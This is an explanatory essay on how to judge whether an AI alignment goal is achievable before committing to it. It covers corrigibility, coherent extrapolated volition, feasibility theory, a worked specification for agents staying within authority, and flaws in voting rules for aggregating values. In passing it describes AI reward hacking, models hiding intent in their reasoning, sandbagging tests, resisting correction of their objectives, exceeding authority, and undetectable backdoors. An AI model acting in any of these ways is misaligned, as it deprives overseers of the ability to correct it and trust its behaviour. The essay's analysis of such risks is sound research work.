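# How to judge whether an alignment goal is achievable before committing to it

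## What an alignment goal is and what committing to one involves

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want them to do. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, traces the idea to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about machines that people cannot effectively interfere with once they are running. Wiener warned that anyone who uses such a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

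The two purposes can differ. Researchers trained an AI agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by rewarding it for points. The agent learned to score highly by going round in circles, and it never finished the race. In this case the developers had written down the wrong objective. A system can also fail when the objective is right, because training may give it a different aim that produces the same behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. Researchers call the first problem outer alignment and the second inner alignment.

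A system can try to do what people want and still make mistakes. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) therefore separate behaviour alignment (the agent does what a human wants) from intent alignment (the agent tries to do what a human wants). They also point out that nobody knows how to express "trying" mathematically, and that asking the system what it is trying to do would not help, because people would not know whether to trust the answer.

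An alignment goal is a stated property that developers want an AI system to have, or a research result intended to give systems that property. Some authors say "alignment target" instead.

### The goal and the method

An alignment goal is distinct from the method for reaching it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) compared explaining the goal to explaining why you want to fly to London, and explaining the method to explaining a Boeing 747. He thought the goal drew too much attention because it was easier to explain. But he also held that a project with a perfect method and a bad goal would fail as surely as one with no method.

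Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found, divides the work more finely in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015). He imagines a civilisation that has learned to fly before it has calculus or celestial mechanics, and that now wants to land people on the Moon. Some of its engineers do safety engineering, which means choosing materials that can withstand the launch and designing escape and life-support systems. Others do target selection by building telescopes and picking a landing site. A third group has to work out how to steer between moving bodies at all, which Soares calls rocket alignment. Its early questions look useless to a practical engineer. One is the angle and speed at which you would have to fire a cannonball to put it into orbit around a perfectly round Earth with no air.

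In AI, safety engineering includes designing software that fails gracefully and giving operators early warnings. Target selection is deciding what a powerful AI system should be for. Alignment theory is the study of how, in principle, to direct such a system towards a specific goal.

Soares adds that a crew can do only some of its targeting in advance. New data may come in during the flight, and the lander may need to change its landing site at the last minute, which it can do only if engineers have designed it to. Similarly, an organisation that picks an alignment goal today can leave itself room to revise the goal, but it has to do the necessary work early.

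Soares also concedes that benchmarks of success are hard to set. Before the first Moon landing, for example, it would have been hard to know whether Newton's account of gravity was enough or whether the engineers needed general relativity. For AI, he proposes the deliberately silly benchmark of programming an enormously powerful computer, with an automated factory and a great deal of money, to reliably make as much diamond as possible. He thinks that anyone who could do this would have completed a large share of alignment research, because learning to direct an AI at all is harder than then directing it toward a particular goal.

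### Five kinds of goal

Perhaps the most familiar goal is that a system follows instructions or intentions. Gabriel (2020) distinguishes the two in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. An agent that follows instructions does what its user literally says, while an agent that follows intentions does what the user meant. King Midas's wish was followed as an instruction, so everything he touched turned to gold. An invented example of this kind of goal, the authorised-scope goal, is that by the end of 2028 a developer has AI agents that step outside what their operator authorised in at most 1 of 10,000 tasks.

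Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition not to resist when people shut it down or modify it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, also say that a corrigible system must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must ensure that any new systems it builds are corrigible too. They found no design that met all their conditions, and the formal results since then are mixed.

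Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Under CEV, the AI would extrapolate the wishes of all of humanity in this way and act where they strongly agree. Critics doubt that the result would be good for everyone.

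A formal guarantee is a mathematical assurance that a system stays within stated limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components, which are a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model represents how the system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces either a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation, which anyone can audit. The assurance holds relative to the world model, so an error in the model can invalidate it.

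Finally, an organisation can promise a research result by a date. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Under its alignment heading, the company aims for models that do not autonomously cause harm and that behave consistently in line with its "Constitution", a document that sets out how they should behave. The roadmap also covers goals outside alignment, such as "world-class internal red-teaming" (having its own staff attack its safeguards against misuse). According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company set that goal in February 2026 with a target of January 2027 and marked it as completed on October 6, 2026. The best-known promise about alignment itself came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which in 2023 gave itself four years.

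### Why the choice of goal and the technical work affect each other

Soares's division might suggest that engineers can learn to steer first and leave the destination to others. Gabriel calls this kind of view the "simple thesis": researchers can solve the technical problem in a way that lets them load whatever values they like later. People who hold it sometimes conclude that the philosophical questions can wait.

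Gabriel's case against it starts from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Some moral theories have the same structure. Act utilitarianism, for instance, tells people to do whatever produces the greatest total happiness, and an agent can maximise a total. Theories that include rights fit less well, because a right is a claim that a person keeps even when overriding it would raise the total. Gabriel suspects it will be hard to guarantee that an agent trained to maximise a score will respect rights. The most promising technique he found, constrained optimisation, requires developers to specify every constraint fully in advance, and even then the agent tends to respect the constraints only approximately. The choice of method may therefore favour some values over others before anyone has discussed which values to choose.

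Gabriel argues that letting a system learn values from examples of human conduct does not avoid the moral question. Somebody still has to decide which people the system should learn from, and whether to leave out the conduct of those who behave badly.

Part of this argument is dated, because Gabriel wrote before companies trained language models on written principles, and a right is easier to put into a sentence than into a reward function, though a model may not follow that sentence under pressure. He also concluded only that methods "may influence" which values developers can encode. But the general point does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kenton and colleagues note that goals differ in the cost and reliability of the relevant data, and this affects which methods are feasible. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, says that separating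 technical from normative work helps narrow a research paper but hides how the two interact.

Whether an alignment goal is achievable always depends on the method used to pursue it. An organisation that settles on a method before choosing a goal has probably already ruled out some goals.

### When work on one kind of alignment sets back another

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that researchers use the word "alignment" for at least three ideals that differ both in what needs to be aligned and in the standard it must meet.

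| Conception | What has to be aligned | Aligned to what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | A system's measurable behaviour on the tasks people give it | The developers' intentions |
| Social judiciousness | Systems in use, together with their social setting | An outside standard of what is good for society |
| Takeover avoidance | Whatever a future, far more capable system optimises for | Any target that does not involve taking control from people |

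Their central claim is that these ideals compete. For example, reducing hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence, makes a model more reliable and less likely to spread misinformation, so it counts as progress on the first two ideals. But it also makes the model more competent, which someone worried about takeover would consider dangerous without specific countermeasures. Better knowledge of its own situation, for instance, could help a misaligned system deceive its overseers or deliberately underperform in tests.

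Training a model to produce better outputs can also make it harder to oversee. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can train them to keep anything objectionable out of that reasoning. The outputs then look better, but the training may teach a model to hide its intent, which would deprive overseers of a source of warning.

Jha and colleagues show that alignment ideals can conflict in plausible cases, but not how often they do. An obvious objection is that such conflicts are rare and that most work helps with every ideal. Jha and colleagues grant that some projects serve more than one ideal. Filtering training data, for example, may help with both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance while barely reducing the capabilities that task reliability needs. They then ask their opponents for positive arguments that the ideals are broadly complementary, and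 report finding none in the literature. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because they have no measurements either. They list as an open research question how often work against hallucination increases the capabilities that scheming requires.

That still matters for a commitment, because a company that promises "We will align our models" could be committing to the goal in any row of the table, and two of its departments could both keep the promise while undoing each other's work.

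### Achievable, desirable and verifiable

People who call an alignment goal "realistic" or "worth pursuing" often run three properties together.

A goal is achievable if a named group that tried to meet it could do so under stated conditions and by a stated date. Achievability is a matter of degree unless the goal is impossible. A goal is desirable if the result of meeting it, fully or partly, would be better than the alternatives. It is verifiable if evidence available in time would let people distinguish a system that meets the goal from one that only appears to.

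A goal can have two of these properties and lack the third. Suppose a government wants to buy a language model that has no backdoor, a secret trigger that makes the model misbehave. The goal is desirable, and it is achievable because an honest developer with a well-guarded training process may well meet it without special effort. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that someone can plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. The government could test the model for a year, find nothing, and still not know whether it has a backdoor. It would have to rely on other evidence, such as records of how the developer trained the model.

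An assistant that carries out every instruction without exception lacks a different property, because it would obey harmful instructions too. Developers could come close to building one, and testers could check it by giving it instructions, including harmful ones.

### What makes a commitment costly to undo

A commitment is a choice that is hard to undo. An organisation commits to an alignment goal when it assigns staff and computing power to it, promises it in public, or bases later plans on it.

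Staff and computers are usually the easiest of these to take back, although researchers who have spent years on one method cannot switch quickly. A public promise is harder to take back, and how much harder depends on its terms. Anthropic calls the items on its roadmap goals, and it keeps an archive of those it has completed or meaningfully modified. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety rules, the blogger thezvi complains that these are "public goals" and not "commitments", and that the things the company does call commitments do not bind it either. What a goal is called matters less than how hard it is to abandon. If a company can revise a goal but has to do so publicly, it has made a mild commitment.

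The greatest risk in committing to a goal is that other people's plans come to depend on it. Suppose a bank hears of the authorised-scope goal and signs contracts to let AI agents handle payments from January 2029. In autumn 2028, the agents still exceed their authority in 1 of 500 tasks. By then the bank has laid off the staff who used to handle payments, and the easiest way out for everyone is to loosen the definition of "authorised".

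Some commitments may be impossible to undo. Soares and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable system that maximises some objective will by default have a reason to prevent people from changing that objective, because the change would score badly by the current one. If they are right, developers might be unable to correct a mistaken goal in a powerful system. They conclude that a failure to produce corrigible agents "seems like sufficient reason to give up on a project". This is close to a stop criterion, a result written down in advance that ends or redirects the work, but they do not say when the failure would count as final.

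Before making such a commitment, an organisation can go through seven checks. It makes sense to do them roughly in this order, because the early ones need little more than thought and any of them can make the later ones unnecessary. For example, if reaching the goal would be a disaster, the organisation doesn't need experiments to learn how feasible it is.

1. State the goal precisely enough that people with the same evidence would agree on whether a system meets it.
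2. Ask whether success would be good, including partial success. Working out what would happen if an AI were successfully aligned to a given goal is known as alignment target analysis.
3. Look for a proof that the goal, as stated, is impossible.
4. Find out whether anyone could recognise success. One obstacle is evaluation awareness: a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.
5. Gather indirect evidence from proxy tests, which are experiments on a present system or an easier task that stand in for a future system or a harder one.
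6. Borrow the tests of other fields. These include the stage gate, a planned point at which a project must meet written criteria to receive further resources, and the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
7. Estimate the odds and decide, with stop criteria in writing. If another test could change the decision, compare its cost with its value of information, which is how much the decision would improve on average if the test came first.

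## Stating the goal so that it can be judged

Nobody can say whether "solving alignment" is achievable, because the phrase doesn't specify which AI systems it covers, what they must not do, how useful they must remain, or who is supposed to solve the problem and by when. Two researchers with the same evidence can give very different odds of success because one is picturing a reliable office assistant and the other an AI fit to run the world.

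### What "solving alignment" could mean

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to answer the title's question for superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. He wants people to avoid a takeover by misaligned AI and to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as ending disease. By "access" he means that people could have these benefits if they chose to, even if they never do.

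People might loosely call several different outcomes a success. Carlsmith's 2025 essay, also titled *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, distinguishes three, all of which require that people keep control:

- People *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents. This is the current situation.
- They *handle* the problem if they build such agents but cannot safely get them to use their main beneficial abilities. For example, they might be able to trust the agents only with mathematical research.
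- They *solve* the problem if they build such agents, can safely get them to use those abilities, and gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence.

People who avoid or handle the problem may still get the benefits another way, perhaps from many fast AI agents only somewhat smarter than humans. Carlsmith calls keeping control without getting the benefits "costly non-failure", and he thinks people should accept it if necessary. Evidence that nobody will solve the problem is therefore not evidence that nobody can avoid or handle it. An organisation that asks only whether the problem can be solved may overlook an easier goal that would have been good enough.

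Carlsmith's definition of solving the problem is also weaker than it sounds. A developer could meet it even if another developer's AI had already gone rogue and humanity lost control soon afterwards.

### Six components of a safety goal

Carlsmith's notes break an AI safety goal into six components. If a statement of the goal leaves one out, readers will probably fill it in differently.

The capability profile is what the system should be able to do. When Carlsmith discusses solving alignment, he has in mind an agent that understands its strategic situation, plans far ahead and has vastly superhuman general abilities. The goal needs to include a capability profile because a developer could otherwise meet most safety goals with a system as limited as a chess program.

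Safety properties specify what the system must not do. Carlsmith requires only that it not cause or take part in a bad takeover, so a system could meet this requirement and still give poor medical advice.

Elicitation concerns which of the system's abilities people can put to use. For instance, a model might be able to help with alignment research even though its developers can't get it to do so. Carlsmith requires that people get enough useful work from the system to contribute significantly to the main benefits of superintelligence.

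Competitiveness is how the developer's techniques compare with other ways of building a similarly capable system. A safe technique that triples the cost of building a system may achieve little if rivals build a similar one without it. Carlsmith requires that nobody else cause a takeover by building something less safe, so the acceptable cost depends on who the rivals are and how cautious they are.

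Verification is how confident people want to be that the system meets the first four requirements. Strictly speaking, Carlsmith doesn't require it, because a system can be safe without anyone knowing it. But he calls going ahead without justified confidence a "cross-your-fingers" strategy, and finds such strategies scary. A goal that people will commit to should state how much confidence they require, because a bank that plans to let AI agents handle payments, for example, can rely only on safety that someone can demonstrate.

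Scaling refers to how confident people want to be that the same techniques would work on more capable models. Carlsmith does not require such confidence either, because people with safe superintelligent help could use it to work out the next step. A developer with a less capable system cannot count on that help, so if it replaces its model twice a year, it needs to say whether the goal covers the replacements.

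### Why an AI need not be safe with unlimited power

When Carlsmith first read Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he pictured a solution as an AI that people would happily give almost unlimited power. Coherent extrapolated volition is a goal of this kind. The builders would have to give the system the right values, or a reliable way to find them, before they lost the ability to correct it. They would also have to foresee everything that could go wrong as it improved itself. Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky that this would be very hard, but thinks it is the wrong standard.

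One of his reasons is that no generation has ever had this much control over the future. People die and leave the world to successors they can no longer correct, and they do not usually conclude that the future will be worthless.

He also points out that an AI's behaviour depends on its options as well as its motives. An AI that would seize power if it were certain to succeed might not try if it would probably fail, or if trying meant doing things it was strongly averse to. Developers can influence both options and motives, so they do not need a system that would behave well in every conceivable environment. If they can still correct the system and shut it down, they can also put off many questions about the long-term future and get its help in answering them.

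This argument is weaker for the most powerful systems. Carlsmith concedes that if an AI could take over easily and in many ways, fear of failure would hardly restrain it, and it could find a way to take over that avoided most of its inhibitions. He also finds it plausible, though not certain, that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent agent from gaining that much power. In that case, people would depend on the motives of at least some of these systems. Anyone who adopts the weaker standard should therefore state the conditions in which the system will operate, and somebody has to maintain those conditions.

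### Achievable for whom, and by when

Whether the goal is achievable depends partly on who is trying to build the system, so even a precise description of the system does not settle the question. Political philosophers face the same problem with proposals such as nuclear disarmament. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), treat feasibility as a relation between an agent, an action, an outcome and a historical context. On this view, it makes little sense to call an outcome feasible without saying who could bring it about, by doing what, and in which circumstances.

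The agent who is meant to achieve a goal can be a group, provided that the group has some way of making decisions and coordinating its members. *Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith, 2012) gives the example of a vineyard whose grapes need picking before they go bad. One person cannot pick them all in time, but a fruit-pickers' union could. A crowd with no way of coordinating does not count as an agent, even if it contains enough pickers. The claim that "humanity can solve alignment" has the same weakness, since humanity has no procedure for deciding who will do what.

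The claim must also specify a time period. Someone who cannot speak Portuguese today can enrol in a class and speak it later. Similarly, a developer that cannot meet a goal with its present staff and methods may be able to acquire what it needs before the deadline.

Once these details are in place, people can ask about feasibility in two ways. The first is to ask for a yes or no, which depends only on hard constraints, the facts that rule an outcome out, such as the laws of logic and physics. *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories* (Lawford-Smith, 2010) gives the example of a theory that requires every citizen to have more than the average national income, which is impossible however much incomes rise. Some hard constraints are temporary, such as the absolute limit of a project's budget.

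This test does not rule out much, because an outcome passes if some agent has an available action that gives it any chance above zero. Lawford-Smith therefore thinks it is more useful to ask *how* feasible an outcome is. The answer depends on soft constraints, which make success less likely without ruling it out. They include economic conditions, institutions, culture and other people's motivation. She writes the degree of feasibility as a conditional probability:

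SF(O) = P(O | max A)

Here O is the outcome and max A is the available action that gives it the best chance. A goal with a low score can still be worth pursuing if success would be good enough.

Lawford-Smith assumes that the agent chooses this action, and deliberately leaves the agent's motivation out of the assessment. Otherwise, people could escape an obligation by pointing out that they were unlikely to fulfil it. This makes sense when the question is what someone ought to do, but it can mislead people who rely on the result. Suppose a developer has a 60% chance of meeting a goal if it keeps trying until the deadline, but only a 50% chance of keeping at it, because it may move the staff to a new product. If giving up means certain failure, its overall chance of success is 30%. The developer can truthfully say that the goal is 60% feasible for it, but a customer should plan on 30%.

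Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, objects that this account mostly moves the difficulty to the ideas of "trying" and of hard and soft constraints. He adds that feasibility often depends on what people know. Space flight was infeasible in the early twentieth century given what people knew then, although the laws of physics allowed it. When an engineer says that nobody can meet some alignment goal, it is worth asking whether she means that nobody yet knows how or that the laws of physics rule it out.

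Hamlin also stresses that actions can be feasible separately but not together. For example, a developer could meet either of two alignment goals that each need 60% of its computing power, but not both. The political theorist David Wiens makes a similar objection to Gilabert and Lawford-Smith. In *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, Silva (2019) replies that people should assess each goal separately before checking which goals are feasible together. Otherwise, you could not call it feasible to bake a chocolate cake on Sunday without checking whether you could also cook everything else you like. Silva's order seems right for alignment goals too, as long as the developer checks the combination before promising both.

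### Why the standard has to come first

Suppose a developer promises only that its "agents should stay within their authority". An operator asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive, and the agent deletes a colleague's archive. The developer can say the request covered the archive, while a critic can call the deletion misalignment. The critic can also call it misalignment when another agent stays within its authority but gives advice that loses money. Until someone defines the standard, critics can count any bad outcome as a failure of alignment and the developer can count any mild one as a success, so no result can show that either is wrong.

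Carlsmith notices something similar in debates about superintelligence, where he thinks people who know the alignment literature well often jump from "this AI does something unwanted" to "this AI is trying to take over". But an AI can do a task badly without seeking power.

To set a standard, developers need more than a general idea of what they want. *How to specify an alignment target* (Juggins, 2025) describes three steps. Developers start with an idea, such as helpfulness, and then write a detailed specification that outsiders can read and dispute. Finally, they translate the specification into a form they can use in training, such as a set of ranked answers.

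Developers can train a model without writing a specification. According to Juggins, Anthropic did so in early work on a "helpful and harmless" assistant. Crowd workers rated the model's answers, and Anthropic used these ratings, along with other data, to train the models that scored the assistant. In practice, "harmless" meant roughly whatever those models scored highly. Juggins notes that the stakes were lower then and that the company was more interested in testing its training method than in defining a rigorous target. But the data used to train a model can't independently test whether the training worked. Anthropic's later Constitution gives outsiders something to compare a model's behaviour with.

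### The authorised-scope goal in full

The invented authorised-scope goal began as the idea that agents should stay within their authority. A specification could read as follows.

> **Version 1.** By December 31, 2028, the developer will have an AI agent that commits a violation in at most 1 of 10,000 tasks. The agent runs on the most capable model the developer sells to businesses. The tasks are a random sample of the office work customers give it, and each would take a skilled person no more than eight hours. The agent must complete at least 95% as many of these tasks as the same model completes without restrictions on its scope. A violation is any use of an account, file, machine or sum of money that the operator's written permission does not cover, whether or not it causes harm. Going ahead without asking when the permission is unclear is also a violation. Outside reviewers decide which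 actions are violations, and they must be 95% confident that the rate is within the limit.

The sentence about unclear permission could decide whether the agent meets the goal. When an AI meets a situation its designers never considered, it may be hard to say what they intended. Carlsmith says that, for his purposes, it is often enough to prevent behaviour the designers would clearly have rejected after a little thought. That works for flagrant cases, such as an AI that tries to kill people, but a developer counting violations also needs a rule for borderline cases, which may be far more common. If 10,000 tasks contain 1 flagrant violation and 20 borderline ones, the agent could meet the goal when only flagrant violations count and miss it by a factor of 21 when borderline ones count too.

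The required confidence matters for a similar reason. To reach 95%, the reviewers would need to see roughly 30,000 tasks without a single violation.

Changing a single term can make the goal trivial or hopeless, even though a press release might describe every variant in the same words.

| Term | Version 1 | Trivial or empty if | Hopeless, or close to it, if |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The developer's most capable model for businesses | Any agent it sells, including one that only reads calendars | Every agent that any company sells |
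| Tasks | A random sample of customers' office work | Tasks that the developer picks | Any task at all, including those that attackers design |
| Failure rate | At most 1 in 10,000 | At most 1 in 2 | Never, over any number of tasks |
| Date | The end of 2028 | "Eventually" | Next week |
| Usefulness | At least 95% as many completed tasks | No minimum | No loss on any task |
| Violation | Any use that the written permission does not cover | Only acts that the agent itself reports as violations | Anything the operator might later regret |

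The usefulness requirement is the one people are most likely to forget. Without it, an agent that refuses every task meets the goal. But allowing no loss of usefulness on any task can make the goal contradictory, because some tasks may be impossible to finish within the authority the operator has granted.

### Changing the goal later

One objection to stating the goal this precisely is that it comes too early. At the start of a project, people understand the problem poorly, so they may write down the wrong goal and spend years on it. For example, operators might respond to the authorised-scope goal by giving their agents blanket permission, which would reduce violations without making anyone safer.

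Version 1 contains a mistake, because its baseline includes tasks that can't be completed within the operator's permission. Suppose the unrestricted model completes 9,000 of 10,000 tasks, but 600 of those 9,000 require exceeding that permission. An equally capable agent that never exceeds its authority could complete at most 8,400. Version 1 requires 95% of 9,000, which is 8,550, so even a perfectly obedient agent would fail.

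The developer can correct this by publishing a second version.

> **Version 2.** As version 1, except that the usefulness requirement counts only tasks that an agent could complete within the operator's permission.

The agent now has to complete 95% of 8,400 tasks, or 7,980. If the developer had promised only that agents would remain "useful", nobody could have done this calculation, and the developer would have found it hard to notice the mistake. A wrong goal is easier to correct when it is precise, as long as the organisation is willing to change it.

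Goals can also go out of date without containing a mistake. Juggins compares them to the rules of politeness, which have changed since Jane Austen's time, so a modern visitor to her England would offend people by accident. Some developers already revise their specifications. Juggins quotes OpenAI's account of updating its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The company used feedback on the first version and ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

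A developer could use a new version of its goal to hide a failure. In the bank example, it could publish a version 3 that counts only harmful violations, which might cut the reported rate from 1 in 500 to 1 in 12,000, and then announce success. To prevent this, the developer could agree at the outset to date and explain every change and to keep reporting results under the old version as well. Customers who had planned around version 2 would then see both numbers. It also matters who approves a new version, because a commitment is weak if the developer can rewrite the goal without asking anyone. Juggins argues that the power in the system lies in the process for setting the target.

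Revising the document also achieves nothing unless people can still change the AI. Juggins describes a lab that chooses a new target each time it trains a model, until its methods stop working on a superhuman system. The last target then becomes permanent, even though the lab had planned to update it. A developer that relies on later versions to correct its mistakes therefore needs its systems to remain correctable, and it should state that as a goal too.

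## Asking whether success would be good

Once a goal is precise, people can ask what would happen if a developer met it. Suppose the goal is an AI that reduces suffering as far as possible, and the developer succeeds. Everyone alive suffers at least a little and the dead don't suffer, so the AI would have a reason to kill everyone painlessly. Better engineering would not prevent this, because the AI would be doing what its developer asked.

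This kind of reasoning is called alignment target analysis. *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* (2024), by Thomas Cederborg and Chi, applies it to "sovereign" AI, a powerful AI that acts without anyone's direct control. The method also works for more modest goals.

In the discussion below the article, Cederborg compares an AI project to a revolution. You can warn revolutionaries that the army will crush them, or that a brutal faction will seize power if they win. People who disagree about whether the army would crush the revolution can still work together on the second warning, which is worth giving even if the revolution is unlikely to succeed.

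### How a voting rule could reward cruelty

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) needs a rule for combining the wishes of billions of people who disagree. One version uses a rule that philosophers designed for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop this rule, based on an idea of Bostrom's, in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their example, Kira is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a theory on which only human welfare matters, 10% to one on which even clams matter, and the rest to two theories that forbid the pie but allow the clams. In her imaginary parliament, each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote.

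If the option with the most votes always won, the other delegates could usually ignore the 10% who represent the clams. Newberry and Ord therefore favour "proportional chances voting", in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. This gives larger groups a reason to bargain with smaller ones.

In 2016, an article on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays, proposed using such a parliament for CEV, with delegates who represent people instead of theories. Cederborg calls this version Parliamentarian CEV (PCEV). Its delegates must bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, although none takes place. One attraction is that a minority with strong feelings has some influence. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of animal-rights activists, who should be able to protect animals if most people gain little from hurting them.

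People with strong feelings of a different kind can have the same influence. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) imagines a few fanatics who consider everyone else a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. They sincerely want this and are not just saying so to get a better deal. He assumes that every delegate represents their person perfectly, and that the parliament votes once, on which successor AI to build.

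The following invented numbers show how the bargaining works if 1% of people are fanatics.

| Outcome | Value to an ordinary person | Value to a fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| What ordinary people want | 1 | 0 |
| A lesser punishment for heretics | −100 | 50 |
| The maximum punishment for heretics | −100,000 | 100 |
| A lottery with a 99% chance of the first outcome and a 1% chance of the maximum punishment | −999.01 | 1 |

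If the delegates make no deal, each votes for their favourite outcome, and they must act as if this led to the lottery in the last row. For an ordinary person, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100,000) = −999.01, so the lesser punishment is better. The fanatics also prefer the lesser punishment, because a guaranteed 50 is better than a 1% chance of 100. Everyone therefore votes for the lesser punishment, and the AI inflicts it on 99% of humanity.

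If the ordinary delegates had voted for what they wanted, they would have had 99% of the votes. The rule makes them give in to a threat that the fanatics could never carry out.

The lesser punishment could still be horrific. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10^15 minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10^15 subjective years. The delegates would accept even this if the AI could think of something far worse.

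### Does the argument work?

In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky uses a simpler example in which 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The lottery is then worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to everyone else, so they would give up the entire future to avoid it. He concludes that nobody should use this lottery as the starting point for bargaining. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

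However, the argument depends on several conditions, one of which is that the fanatics are willing to compromise. If their values were exactly opposed to everyone else's, any deal that was better than the lottery for one side would be worse for the other. There would be no deal, and the fanatics would lose the vote by 99 to 1. The rule benefits only people who prefer a guaranteed cruelty to a small chance of a greater one.

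The maximum punishment must also be bad enough to make up for the small number of fanatics. If there were only 8 of them among 8 billion people, the lottery would give them a one-in-a-billion chance. Ordinary delegates would then accept an outcome worth −100 only if the maximum punishment was worse than about −101 billion. Cederborg thinks a clever AI could always devise something that bad. But people's aversion may level off, so that beyond some point a worse punishment no longer seems worse to them.

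The numbers also don't determine where the bargaining ends. Ordinary people would accept anything better than −999.01, and the fanatics anything better than 1, so a mild punishment could satisfy both sides. Cederborg shows how much the fanatics could extract, which may be far more than they would get.

Finally, the fanatics must still want to punish people after extrapolation. With more knowledge and time to think, some of them might no longer want to punish anyone. Cederborg deliberately sets this question aside.

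These conditions make the outcome less certain, but I would not expect anyone to launch an irreversible system on the hope that one of them fails. The proposal was fairly prominent, yet the flaw went unnoticed for about seven years. Cederborg and Chi suggest that the change of setting explains why the rule looked safe. Moral theories rarely require other moral theories to suffer, so the flaw does little harm inside Kira's head, but among billions of people, some will want to hurt others.

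Dale and Saad also argue for a parliamentary approach to alignment in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Whether such a proposal has the same flaw depends on whom the delegates represent and what they expect to happen if they fail to agree.

### A repair, and a broader claim

Cederborg proposes a change to the rule to show that the problem can be avoided even when there are fanatics. The AI would ignore any preference about a person, say Steve, unless the preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. The fanatics' wish to torture Steve would no longer count, so their delegates would have nothing to threaten him with.

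This change probably works for the case he describes, but it creates new problems. If Steve is violent, his neighbours' wish that someone restrain him is a preference about Steve, and Steve may not approve of it. A fanatic might also sincerely believe that punishment will save Steve's soul, which looks like concern for Steve's well-being.

Cederborg goes further and argues that individuals should oppose any AI that does what a group wants, because billions of other people would decide which preferences about them the AI adopts. This is less convincing, because a group can adopt rules that protect each member, as countries do with constitutional rights. Cederborg could reply that an AI bound by such rules no longer simply does what the group wants, but that would make his claim partly a matter of definition. How dangerous it is for individuals to lack control also depends on what the other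 people want.

### Letting the majority decide

An obvious response to the fanatics is to replace the lottery with majority rule. Cederborg and Chi show what could happen if an AI followed the Condorcet criterion, a standard test of voting methods. Under this criterion, an option must win if it would beat every other option in a head-to-head majority vote.

Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and slightly prefer to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Their favourite option beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so the AI must choose it, regardless of how strongly people feel. If each member of the majority gains 1 and each member of the minority loses 1,000, then among 100 people the gains total 51 and the losses total 49,000.

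The conclusion follows from the definition. The minority can't win over the majority by offering something in return, because the vote decides the whole future, and the majority's favourite future already includes everything the minority could offer.

The premise is more doubtful, because real majorities are usually coalitions that disagree about a lot, and few people want to hurt half of humanity. But a majority could do great damage without being cruel. If it wanted only slightly more land or energy, the AI could take everything from the minority to provide it. Oppressing half the population is risky and expensive in ordinary politics, but a sufficiently powerful AI could remove both the risk and the expense.

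### Objections to doing this analysis now

Some readers of *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* doubted the work was needed. One thought nobody should ever build a sovereign AI because it would always be too dangerous, and wanted powerful systems kept in secure laboratories modelled on the physics centre CERN. Cederborg replied that even if this is right, someone may try to build one anyway, and showing the designers what success would mean is one way to stop them. People who want such an AI soon and people who never want it can work together on finding flaws.

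Another reader preferred to start with corrigible agents that follow people's instructions and leave more ambitious goals for later. Arbital also recommends this order, since it describes CEV as far too difficult for a first AI. Cederborg and Chi reply that the delay may be short. In one of their examples, a global electorate controls a limited AI that can stop all competing AI projects. A large but shrinking majority might then launch its favourite sovereign AI while it still has the votes, even if nobody has checked the design properly.

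They also doubt that an AI assistant could do all the checking. An assistant that helps people get "what we want" needs a definition of "we" and a way to handle disagreement among us. PCEV's flaw was that it got these wrong. The reader, however, thought governments and armed forces were unlikely to hand power to an AI irreversibly. There is little evidence either way, but a few people could analyse proposed goals without delaying work on corrigibility, so the two conflict less than the argument implies.

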